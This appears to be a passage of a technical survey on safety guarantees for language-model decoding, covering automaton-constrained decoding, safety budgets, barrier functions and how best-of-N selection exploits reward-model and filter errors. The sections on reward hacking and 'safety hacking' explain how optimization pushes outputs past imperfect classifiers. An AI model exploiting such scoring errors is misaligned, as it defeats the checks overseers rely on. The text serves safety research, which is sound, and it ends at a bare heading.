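A decoder can guarantee some properties of a text exactly. For example, an answer that other software has to read must follow a fixed format, which a finite automaton can often describe. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a text one token at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts the text if the machine ends in an approved state. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so the decoder can run the automaton alongside it. Before each draw, the decoder removes every token that would make an approved state unreachable. Every finished answer therefore fits the format, whatever the model's probabilities.

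Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, extended this guarantee to diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once. These models draw the token at each position independently, so removing bad tokens position by position is not enough. In their example, a two-character text must be a valid number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a decimal point is allowed in either position, but the sampler can also produce "..", which is invalid. If "1" and "." were equally likely in each position, this would happen a quarter of the time.

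Their algorithm works backwards through the text and adds up, for each state of the automaton, the probability of all valid ways to finish from there. It then draws tokens in proportion to these totals. In the example, it would produce "11", "1." and ".1" a third of the time each, and never "..". The algorithm does this in every round of filling in, so the final text also meets the constraint.

An automaton can ban a list of words, but it can't define harm. Keyword filters fail when somebody rephrases the text, as Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) note in *Barrier Steering*. They also block warnings, which use much the same words as the instructions they warn against. A safety constraint therefore needs a trained model to recognize harm, and the strength of any theorem about the constraint depends on whether the proof assumes that the model's output is correct.

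### Optimizing the text itself

*Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (Kumar, Malmi and colleagues, 2021) describes an early method for enforcing learned constraints by applying Lagrange multipliers to the text during decoding. The method was meant to control style and meaning rather than safety. One constraint required a rewritten sentence to have at least a 50% probability of being formal, according to a classifier.

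Their program fixes the length of the sentence and starts with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary at each position. It then adjusts these distributions by gradient descent to make the sentence more probable under the language model. Each constraint has a multiplier, which rises during the descent whenever the classifier's score is on the wrong side of the threshold. After 100 steps, the program takes the most probable token at each position. Kumar and colleagues saw the same oscillation that occurs with multipliers in training, and added a damping term to reduce it.

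The method guarantees nothing about a particular sentence. If no draft meets all the constraints, the program returns one anyway. In early experiments, the optimizer quickly found sentences that satisfied the classifiers but read badly. Gradient methods are a standard way to fool a classifier, and optimizing against the constraints amounted to doing so. Kumar and colleagues then started with loose thresholds and tightened them gradually, which kept the sentences more fluent but did not make the classifiers more accurate.

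### A safety budget for each answer

State augmentation turns a limit on every run into an ordinary optimization problem. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Sauté RL* for tasks such as landing a plane, where success on average is not enough. In a standard CMDP, the state does not include the cost accumulated so far. *Sauté RL* adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so the policy can choose safer actions as the budget shrinks. Ji and colleagues apply the same idea to text in InferenceGuard.

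The budget $z$ starts at the safety limit $d$. After each token, the decoder subtracts that token's safety cost $c_t$:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

The division by the discount factor $\gamma$ is needed because later costs count for less, so the same remainder covers more of them. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the rule is plain subtraction. Ji and colleagues express helpfulness as a task cost $\ell_t$, the negative of the reward, and replace it with

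$$\tilde{\ell}_t = \begin{cases} \ell_t & \text{if } z_t > 0, \\ +\infty & \text{if } z_t \le 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the budget is 1, there is no discounting, and the first four tokens cost 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.3. The decoder has 0.3 left, so it can still write a token that costs 0.2, but a token that costs 0.5 would make the total task cost infinite. Every answer starts with a new budget, so harmless answers to other people cannot offset a harmful one. Because the budget is part of the state, a single policy can work under different limits.

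Ji and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for this new problem has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget *almost surely*, or with probability one. If the policy had any positive probability of exceeding the budget, multiplying that probability by the infinite cost of exceeding it would make the expected cost infinite.

The proof requires that safety costs are never negative. The infinite task cost applies as soon as the budget runs out, which is equivalent to limiting the total safety cost only if later tokens cannot restore budget that earlier tokens used. Ji and colleagues consider this assumption natural for text. However, their experiments use the cost model from *Safe RLHF*, which gives safe answers negative scores, so its output satisfies the assumption only if negative scores are clipped to zero.

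A finite expected cost also requires that some policy can always stay within the budget. Ji and colleagues treat a remaining budget of exactly zero as a violation, so a limit of zero would exclude even text without any cost. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues avoid this in *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation* by letting the safety state reach zero without a violation.

Software cannot work with an infinite penalty, so InferenceGuard uses a large number $n$ instead. Ji and colleagues show that the optimal cost under a finite $n$ converges to the optimal cost under an infinite one, but they state the safety theorem only for the infinite case. This gap is small for text, because appending a token has no random effects. Without discounting, any $n$ above the highest possible task cost therefore makes every answer over the budget worse than every answer within it. For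 a robot, such a threshold need not exist, because a large gain can outweigh a finite penalty that applies only with a tiny probability.

The gap between the theorem and the working system is larger. The theorem describes an optimal policy, whereas InferenceGuard compares a limited number of continuations. When it cannot score unfinished text directly, it relies on a small network called a critic, which takes the language model's hidden states (the lists of numbers the model computes while processing text) as input. The critic predicts whether the budget will last to the end of the answer and how good the answer will be. No theorem covers the critic's mistakes. With one of the two language models tested, about 9% of the answers exceeded the budget. The budget also records only the learned cost, so a harmful sentence that the cost model scores at zero uses none of it.

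### How large a penalty has to be

The finite number $n$ is an exact penalty, meaning it is large enough that breaking the limit never gives the best score. Ordinary penalties lack this property because they also penalize harm below the limit. In the earlier household-cleaner example, subtracting a multiple of the whole cost selected the right answer only if the weight was between 1 and 2. If the penalty applies only to cost *above* the limit of 1, answer A scores $9 - 2\lambda$, while B and C keep their full rewards of 7 and 5. Any weight above 1 then selects B, so the developer can choose a high weight without losing helpfulness.

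Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use such a penalty in training. Let $J_R$ be the model's expected reward and $J_C$ its expected cost minus the limit. They maximize

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max(0, J_C(\pi))$$

with a fixed weight $\lambda$, in place of a multiplier that changes during training. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best model under this objective and $\pi^*$ the best model within the limit. Since $\pi^*$ pays no penalty,

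$$J_R(\hat\pi) - \lambda \max(0, J_C(\hat\pi)) \ge J_R(\pi^*).$$

So $\hat\pi$ earns at least as much reward as $\pi^*$, and its violation is at most the difference between their rewards, divided by $\lambda$. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, that difference is at most $2R$, so setting $\lambda = 2R/\varepsilon$ keeps the violation at or below any chosen $\varepsilon$.

Pandit and colleagues state the theorem with the smaller weight $R/\varepsilon$, which is enough when rewards cannot be negative but not in general. For example, a safe answer might have reward −1 and cost 0, and a risky answer reward 1 and cost 1, with a limit of 0. For $\varepsilon = 0.6$, their formula gives a weight of about 1.67. The risky answer then scores −0.67 and beats the safe one, which scores −1, even though it violates the limit by 1. The missing factor of two does not affect the idea. Their software uses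 a moderate fixed weight instead of the formula and includes the usual KL penalty, which the theorem leaves out.

The duality argument for average limits gives a sharper result. No violation is worthwhile if the penalty per unit of excess cost is higher than the optimal Lagrange multiplier. In the two-answer example with a limit of 0.25, the optimal multiplier was 3.10. An exact penalty with a weight of 5 leaves the probability of the risky answer at the permitted 25%, whereas an ordinary penalty with the same weight lowers it to about 5%. A weight of 2 is too low, and the probability rises to 50%. The developer can therefore use any weight safely above the multiplier without knowing the multiplier's exact value.

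Despite its name, the method still limits average cost. Pandit and colleagues say so, and argue that limiting the cost of every answer would make training brittle. Their formula applies the maximum to the average, not to each answer's cost, so a harmless answer can still offset a harmful one.

Their cost model is a classifier that scores answers between 0 and 1, which at least limits the credit a very safe answer can earn. The certificate applies to these scores, and only if training has fully optimized the model.

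### Predicting how an unfinished answer will end

Value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) present in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, does not judge the unfinished text itself but forecasts how it will end. The value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the reference model, if it continued normally from there, would produce a safe answer:

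$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\text{finished answer is safe} \mid x, y_{\le t}\right].$$

At each step, the method removes the tokens that would bring the value below a threshold $\tau$ and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of all next-token distributions that avoid the removed tokens.

For example, suppose three next tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2. The current value is the average of these values weighted by probability, 0.80. A threshold of 0.5 removes the last token, which raises the average to 0.87. Removal never lowers the average, because every removed token has a lower value than every token that stays. Einbinder and colleagues apply this argument at each step to prove that, for every prompt, a safe answer is at least as likely with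 the filter as without it. They also prove that every partial answer the filter permits has a probability of at least $\tau$ of ending safely.

If the true values were known and at least one first token passed, this floor would make every finished answer safe with probability one, even with a low threshold. Nothing remains to predict once an answer is complete, so its value is 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, and any threshold above zero blocks the token that would complete an unsafe answer. After a first token passes, there is always a next token the filter can allow, because the value of a partial answer is the average over its possible next tokens, and at least one of them must be as good as that average.

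The threshold mostly determines how early the filter intervenes, and so how often it disturbs an answer that would have been safe anyway. Einbinder and colleagues bound the share of safe answers whose value drops below $\tau$ at any point:

$$P\left[V \text{ falls below } \tau \mid \text{safe}\right] \le \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)} \,\middle|\, \text{safe}\right],$$

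where $p(x)$ is the probability that the reference model answers prompt $x$ safely. Prompts contribute to the set of safe answers in proportion to $p(x)$, so the expectation reduces to the overall unsafe rate divided by the overall safe rate, provided that every prompt has some chance of a safe answer. If 80% of the model's answers are safe, this ratio is 0.25. A threshold of 0.2 then disturbs at most 6.25% of safe answers and a threshold of 0.5 at most 25%. At 0.8 the bound reaches 100% and is useless.

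The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V)/V$. Among answers that end safely, these odds do not increase on average from one token to the next. Ville's inequality, a standard result about such processes, then limits the probability that they ever reach a high level.

The true values are unknown, so in practice a small network estimates them from the model's hidden states, after training on answers that another language model has labeled safe or unsafe. Its estimates for the next tokens need not average to its estimate for the current text, so the proof no longer applies. Einbinder and colleagues repair the bound on needless interventions with conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets the threshold using a separate set of safe answers. This requires no assumption about the network's accuracy, but the labeling model's labels determine which interventions count as needless,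 and they give no corresponding bound on harmful answers that get through. The argument that finished answers are always safe also fails, because the network can give a high value to a complete but harmful text.

Still, a hard threshold has an advantage when the estimates are wrong. Several other decoders multiply each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, so every error in the value changes the distribution. If errors are at most 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 10, the probability of some set of tokens can shift by up to 46 percentage points. A hard threshold can wrongly keep or remove only tokens whose values lie within 0.1 of it. If 90% of the probability lies above the threshold, including 5% just above it, and another 5% lies just below, the largest shift is about 6 percentage points. The advantage disappears when most tokens are near the threshold.

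The software also does not always enforce the constraint. It draws a fixed number of candidate tokens and keeps the first whose estimated value meets the threshold. If none does, it keeps the one with the highest estimated value.

### Steering the hidden state

Control barrier functions come from control engineering, where they keep a moving system inside a safe region. The function $b$ is positive inside the region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller must ensure that

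$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -a\,b$$

for some constant $a > 0$. For a car approaching a wall, $b$ could be the distance to the wall. If $a$ is 0.5 per second, the car may approach at 5 meters per second from 10 meters away, but only at 1 meter per second from 2 meters away. The permitted speed falls to zero with the distance, so the car never hits the wall.

BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues' method, applies this rule to a language model's hidden states. The researchers collect safe and unsafe answers and record the hidden state at every token. They give each state the label of the whole answer, so even the harmless opening words of a harmful answer count as unsafe. They then train a neural network to learn a barrier function that should be positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones.

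During generation, the method treats the change from one token's hidden state $s_{t-1}$ to the next, $s_t$, as the system's motion. If that motion violates the barrier condition, it looks for the closest alternative $u$ that satisfies it:

$$\min_u \; \|u - (s_t - s_{t-1})\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(s_t)^{\top} u + a\,b(s_t) \ge 0.$$

A simple formula gives the solution $u$, which is just enough motion in the direction in which $b$ rises fastest. The method replaces the hidden state with $s_{t-1} + u$ and lets the model continue. To enforce several barriers at once, such as one for violence and one for privacy, it merges them into a smooth function that is never higher than the lowest barrier, so keeping that function positive keeps all of them positive.

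Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected motion satisfies the merged condition. Locally, states inside the learned region then stay inside, and states outside move back towards it at an exponential rate. The proof requires smooth barriers, which the network design ensures. It also assumes that the hidden state moves smoothly over one token and that the difference between successive states describes that motion well. This is a stronger assumption for text than for a car, because the next token is drawn at random and can change the hidden state abruptly.

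Recovery can also be slow. The main experiments use $a = 0.01$ per token, so at the slowest recovery the condition permits, a violation takes about 69 tokens to halve, during which a model can write several sentences. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the barriers capturing the intended kind of safety and is not a worst-case guarantee for the generated text. The theorem therefore applies to a learned region of hidden states and does not establish that text generated from within that region is harmless.

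### Adding a safety margin

A barrier function lets the state come as close to the boundary as it likes, provided it does not cross. A small error in the classifier or the model of motion could then be enough to produce a violation. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, therefore require a minimum distance. Their clearance $m$ is a toxicity threshold minus the score that a classifier gives to the last token's internal vector. They choose a margin $\varepsilon$ that the clearance must stay above, a higher target $m^*$ and a barrier Lyapunov function such as

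$$W(m) = \log \frac{m}{m - \varepsilon}.$$

$W$ grows without limit as the clearance approaches the margin. Whenever the clearance is below its target, the filter makes $W$ decay exponentially towards $W(m^*)$. $W$ therefore stays finite, so the clearance cannot reach the margin. The theorem guarantees that the clearance never falls below its starting value or its target, whichever is lower.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. The filter acts on the first token's vector and can influence the last token only through the network's attention mechanism. It therefore controls the clearance's acceleration, not its speed, and cannot immediately stop a fall that is already under way. With the settings from the researchers' simulation ($\varepsilon = 0.1$, $m^* = 0.3$ and a decay rate of 2), the theorem covers a prompt that starts with a clearance of 0.2 only if that clearance is already rising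 by at least 0.115 per unit of time.

The classifier must be twice differentiable, and its gradient must not vanish in the region where the filter operates. The first token must also be able to move the last one in every direction, which must be verified for each network. The guarantee no longer holds if the state leaves the verified region. It also requires that the filter be free to intervene as strongly as necessary.

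Singh and colleagues prove their result for an idealized version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In this version, a continuous flow replaces the separate layers, and time in the equations stands for depth in the network. The equations leave out the random drawing of tokens. The theorem therefore limits a classifier's score inside a mathematical model and does not yet apply to the text that a deployed system writes.

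The proofs account for one source of error in the safety measure. If the original classifier is not smooth enough, the filter can use a smooth copy. If their scores never differ by more than $\eta$, a margin of $\varepsilon$ for the copy guarantees a margin of at least $\varepsilon - \eta$ for the original. But this bound on the difference must hold for every possible state, and it doesn't show how closely either classifier's scores match actual harm.

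Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with only two tokens, each a point on a circle. The clearance never became negative in 150 trials, but in two of them (1.3%) it fell below the margin that the theorem guarantees. This does not contradict the proof, which assumes that the filter adjusts its intervention continuously, while the program adjusts it at intervals. They suspect that the intervals caused the breaches, since the required correction changes fastest near the margin, but they have not yet tested shorter intervals.

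## Proofs about what selection does to a filter's errors

Most of the guarantees for single answers assume that the learned safety measure is right, or wrong by at most a known amount. Wachi and colleagues drop that assumption. They study a system that returns the highest-reward answer that passes a filter, where the filter sometimes accepts a harmful answer. Selecting by reward can make harmful answers frequent in the output even if the filter rarely accepts them. Ordinary best-of-N has a similar problem without a filter, and researchers have studied that case for longer.

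### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system selects too strongly for a high reward model score. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then ran best-of-N with a small model and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

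As N grew, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence from the reference model, which for best-of-N is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gain in gold reward follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is gone at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because this divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the decline is slow. If the peak is at 100 draws, the formula puts the point where nothing is left of the gain at about 5 million draws. The researchers chose the formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still fitted.

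Random noise in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average then has an expected true reward 2 points above average. With more selection, the expected true reward rises only half as much as the score, but selection never lowers it. For the true reward to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, such as being larger among the highest-scoring answers.

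More training data delays the fall, though with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and recorded the highest gold reward at any N up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons $M$. Their theory gives the same form. If true rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, a share $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, and the selected answers have a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference model, then the gain is at most

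$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Doubling the highest possible gain therefore requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because a plain logarithm fitted the measurements for the smallest reward model almost equally well.

### Soft and pessimistic selection

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the answer with the highest learned reward is often one that the reward model overrates, and the overestimate tends to grow with the number of answers drawn.

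They analyze it by replacing each learned reward with its percentile $u$ among the reference model's answers. If $r^*(u)$ is the average true reward at percentile $u$, best-of-N has an expected true reward of

$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r^*(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

The factor $N u^{N-1}$ puts more weight on the top percentiles as N grows. The main theorem of Khalaf and colleagues states that, for any bounded true reward, $f$ either moves in one direction only or changes direction exactly once, but this is too general. For a counterexample (not from the paper), let the true reward be 1 between the 80th and 99th percentiles and in the top 0.01%, and 0 elsewhere. The expected true reward then climbs to about 0.83 at 15 draws, drops to about 0.05 at 500, and approaches 1 at 100,000. The conclusion holds for best-of-N if the true reward rises to a single peak and then falls as the percentile increases,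 which is the usual picture of reward hacking. The theorem's title also describes reward hacking as inevitable, but the theorem allows the expected true reward to rise forever.

If there is a single peak, the paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, locates it by finding the N at which the derivative of $f$ is zero. HedgeTune needs true rewards for a calibration set, which in practice means scores from a stronger and more expensive judge.

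The same algorithm can tune $\beta$ in soft best-of-N, the selection method that suits LARA's calibration. Soft best-of-N picks one of N draws at random, here with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the learned reward misleading only for the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more draws, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N.

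Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward is lost for a given error in the reward model. They measure the error by $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square difference between learned and true reward over the reference model's answers. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the reference model, because the answer has to be among the N draws. Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which selection changes the probability of $y$. The average error of the selected answer is then at most

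$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w\,|\hat r - r^*|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]}\;\varepsilon \;\le\; \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

The last step holds because $w$ averages 1 and never exceeds N. This error term grows with N, while the risk of having no good answer among the draws shrinks. In full, the shortfall from a better model $\pi^*$ is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R_{\max}\, C \ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon,$$

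where rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the better model's answers. If that model always gives one particular answer, and the reference model gives it 1% of the time, $C$ is 100.

With the best N, this bound is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. No method can guarantee a shortfall much below $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.01 for best-of-N, compared with an ideal of 0.001. In some cases, provably, no choice of N closes this gap.

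Their alternative, called pessimistic because it distrusts very high scores, gives each answer the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \theta}{\beta}\right),$$

with the cutoff $\theta$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For example, if three equally likely answers have rewards 1, 2 and 3 and $\beta$ is 1, the cutoff is 1 and the answers get probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The weights grow in a straight line with the reward, whereas the usual KL penalty leads to exponential weights. The difference is dramatic for a rare, badly overrated answer. Suppose one answer in a million has a learned reward of 20, all others have 0, and $\beta$ is 1. With exponential weights, the ideal KL-regularized model returns the overrated answer more than 99% of the time. With linear weights, it returns that answer about 21 times in a million.

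For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee of Huang, Block and colleagues does not get worse as N grows. With the right $\beta$, it matches the ideal $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ up to a constant, but choosing that $\beta$ requires knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer rarely does. The practical benefit also depends on the reward model. On grade-school math problems with 8,192 draws, best-of-N with the weakest reward model lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6%, while tuned pessimistic selection left it roughly unchanged. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and pessimistic selection by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

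*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N remains open to reward hacking even when the goal is to win comparisons rather than to maximize expected reward. It proposes a variant that provably avoids reward hacking, but notes that the variant may be too cautious in practice.

### When the filter accepts unsafe answers

A safety filter adds a second source of error because it can accept unsafe answers. Wachi and colleagues divide the answers to a prompt that pass the filter into $A$, the truly safe ones, and $B$, the unsafe ones. Contamination is the fraction of passing answers that are in $B$. Safety hacking occurs when constrained best-of-N returns an answer from $B$.

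How often this happens depends on how likely each group is to produce very high rewards. For any threshold $t$, define

$$\Psi_A(t) = P_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[y \in A,\; \hat r(x,y) > t\big], \qquad \Psi_B(t) = P_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[y \in B,\; \hat r(x,y) > t\big].$$

Each is the chance that a single draw belongs to the group and scores above $t$. Safety hacking is certain if no draw from $A$ scores above $t$ and at least one draw from $B$ does. The probability of this event gives a lower bound:

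$$P[\text{hacking}] \;\ge\; \big(1 - \Psi_A(t)\big)^N - \big(1 - \Psi_A(t) - \Psi_B(t)\big)^N.$$

Conversely, safety hacking is impossible if some draw from $A$ scores above a threshold $s$ and none from $B$ does. The upper bound is one minus the probability of that event:

$$P[\text{hacking}] \;\le\; 1 - \big(1 - \Psi_B(s)\big)^N + \big(1 - \Psi_A(s) - \Psi_B(s)\big)^N.$$

Both bounds hold for every N and every threshold, so one can choose the thresholds that make them tightest.

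In the clearest case, some unsafe answers pass the filter and have a higher reward than any safe answer. Suppose these make up 1% of draws. If $t$ is the highest reward a safe answer can have, $\Psi_A(t)$ is 0 and $\Psi_B(t)$ is 0.01, so the lower bound is $1 - 0.99^N$. That is 0.63 for 100 draws and 0.99 for 500. The filter's error rate is the same in both cases, but a set of 500 draws almost always includes one of these unsafe answers, which the system then returns.

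Safety hacking does not require complete separation. Its probability depends on the expected number of draws from each group above a threshold, $N\Psi_A$ and $N\Psi_B$. By a corollary, if there is a threshold above which the expected number of draws is 0.1 for safe outputs and 3 for unsafe ones, the chance of safety hacking is at least 86%. If the expected numbers are instead 3 safe and 0.1 unsafe, the chance is at most 15%.

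If safe and unsafe answers that pass the filter have the same distribution of rewards, each passing draw is equally likely to be selected, so the unsafe share of the output equals the contamination for any N. If safe answers are more likely to reach the highest rewards, more draws can make the output safer. Amplification, the rise of the unsafe share above contamination, requires unsafe answers to be more likely than safe ones to reach the highest rewards.

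When that advantage persists at ever higher rewards, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The theorem requires thresholds $t_N$ for which $N\Psi_A(t_N)$ goes to zero while $N\Psi_B(t_N)$ grows without limit. Errors in the reward model can produce such thresholds. Suppose these errors have roughly normal upper tails, with standard deviation $\sigma_A$ for safe passing answers and a larger $\sigma_B$ for unsafe ones. The largest overestimates among $N$ draws are then about $\sigma_A\sqrt{2\ln N}$ and $\sigma_B\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The gap between them grows with $N$, so it eventually exceeds any fixed advantage safe answers have in true reward.

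### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

An average error over the reference model's answers says little about the few answers that selection seeks out. Wachi and colleagues show this with only two possible answers:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | $1 - \varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Filter score (threshold $b$) | 1 | $b$ |
| True reward | 0 | 0 |
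| Learned reward | 0 | $\xi$ |

Here $\varepsilon$ is the probability of the unsafe answer, and $\xi$ can be any positive number. The unsafe answer barely passes the filter, and its learned reward is slightly too high. The root-mean-square error is $b\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for the filter and $\xi\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for the reward model, so both errors approach zero as $\varepsilon$ does. But constrained best-of-N returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears among the draws, which has probability $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N$. Drawing $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ answers makes this probability at least $1 - \delta$.

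If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, the filter is right 99.99% of the time, and with $\xi = 0.01$ the reward model's average error is 0.0001. Yet best-of-N with about 30,000 draws gives a 95% chance of an unsafe output. The size of the reward error hardly matters, because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards.

The same construction also shows that a developer with a fixed number of draws can rely on a sufficiently accurate filter. A system can return an unsafe answer only if it draws one that passes the filter, so the chance of safety hacking is at most N times the probability that a single draw is unsafe and passes. With 256 draws and a probability of one in a million, this is less than 0.03%. But the probability must be this small for each prompt, and an average over ordinary traffic can hide a few prompts on which the filter does much worse. If the conditions that make hacking certain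 hold on a share $\rho$ of prompts, the overall hacking rate in the limit is at least $\rho$.

### The toy simulation

Wachi and colleagues simulated the mechanism with three kinds of answer. Safe answers that pass make up 39% of draws, unsafe answers that pass make up 1%, and the filter correctly rejects the remaining 60%. Contamination is therefore 1/40, or 2.5%. The true reward is 0.8 for the safe passing answers and 0.2 for the unsafe ones. The learned reward adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

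With one draw, the unsafe share among returned answers was 0.023, close to the contamination. With 8,192 draws, it was 0.9996, and the average true reward had fallen from about 0.79 to 0.20. A rough calculation explains why. The 8,192 draws include about 3,195 safe passing answers, and the best of them has a learned reward of about 1.5. Only about 82 unsafe answers pass, but each has roughly a 9% chance of exceeding 1.5, so at least one almost certainly does.

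Control runs support this explanation. When both groups had the same noise of 0.2, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 draws, because the safe answers' higher true reward then decided the ranking. With noise of 0.6 for unsafe answers, the unsafe share reached 0.697 at 8,192 draws. Choosing at random among passing answers kept the unsafe share near the contamination at every N, so drawing more candidates does no harm without the ranking.

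The simulation assumes the dangerous pattern of errors, so it cannot show how often real reward models overrate unsafe answers in this way. Wachi and colleagues also test for this pattern with language models.

### Limiting amplification

The pessimistic approach carries over to constrained selection. The starting point is now the reference model restricted to the passing set, written $\pi_{\text{pass}}$. For a selection rule that returns answers with probabilities $\pi(y)$, the coverage coefficient is

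$$C = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{pass}}(y)}.$$

It equals 1 if the rule picks passing answers at random, and it grows as the rule concentrates on fewer of them. A rule that picks at random from half of the passing set, measured by probability, has a coefficient of 2. If $\kappa$ is the contamination, Wachi and colleagues prove that

$$\big|P[\text{unsafe}] - \kappa\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

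To prove this, let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{pass}}(y)$ be the weight that the rule puts on each passing answer. The difference on the left is the covariance between this weight and whether the answer is unsafe. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, which here are $\sqrt{C-1}$ and $\sqrt{\kappa(1-\kappa)}$.

With a contamination of 2% and a coverage coefficient of 2, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} = 0.14$. The unsafe probability is therefore at most about 16%, eight times the contamination. This bound can be reached: a rule that makes every unsafe passing answer eight times as likely, and every safe one about 0.86 times as likely, has a coefficient of exactly 2 and returns an unsafe answer 16% of the time.

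Best-of-N has no such limit that holds for every N. If no two rewards are equal, the coefficient for picking the best of $m$ passing answers is $m^2/(2m-1)$, or roughly $m/2$. This calculation is not in the paper. With 2% contamination, the bound is about 40% for 16 passing answers, and for 100 passing answers it reaches 100%, so it rules nothing out.

Constrained pessimistic sampling is designed to keep the coefficient low. It discards the answers that the filter rejects, clips the remaining rewards to a fixed range so that a single extreme score cannot dominate, and then applies the linear weights of Huang, Block and colleagues. If the range has width $S$, the coefficient is at most $1 + S/\beta$ for any number of draws. A larger $\beta$ keeps the choice closer to random and lowers the reward somewhat.

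In the toy simulation, with a range of 4 and $\beta = 1$, this method returned unsafe answers 1.5% to 2.4% of the time at every N, and the true reward stayed near 0.79. With a coefficient of up to 5 and a contamination of 2.5%, the theorem guarantees only that the unsafe share is at most about 34%. As $\beta$ shrinks, the method behaves more like best-of-N. At 8,192 draws, the unsafe share rose to 4.2% for $\beta = 0.1$ and 15.2% for $\beta = 0.02$.

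Coverage control cannot remove contamination, because it uses no information about which passing answers are unsafe. It only limits how far the output can depart from a random choice among the passing answers, and a random choice is unsafe with probability $\kappa$. This limit can hurt when the reward model ranks safe answers higher. In the simulation with equal noise, plain best-of-N eliminated unsafe outputs, which a rule that stays close to a random choice could not do. In their language-model test, Wachi and colleagues also found that constrained best-of-N did better than the pessimistic method with one reward model.

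Only a better filter reduces the contamination itself. If $\varepsilon_g$ is the filter's root-mean-square error, $b$ its threshold and $q$ the share of draws that pass, then

$$\kappa \le \frac{\varepsilon_g^2}{b^2 q},$$

because the filter's score is wrong by at least $b$ on every unsafe answer that passes. With an error of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.95, contamination is at most 1.4% if 80% of draws pass, but the bound rises to 22% if only 5% do. A filter can therefore be equally accurate on two prompts and leave a much more contaminated passing set on the one where it rejects nearly everything.

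### Errors under a price on cost

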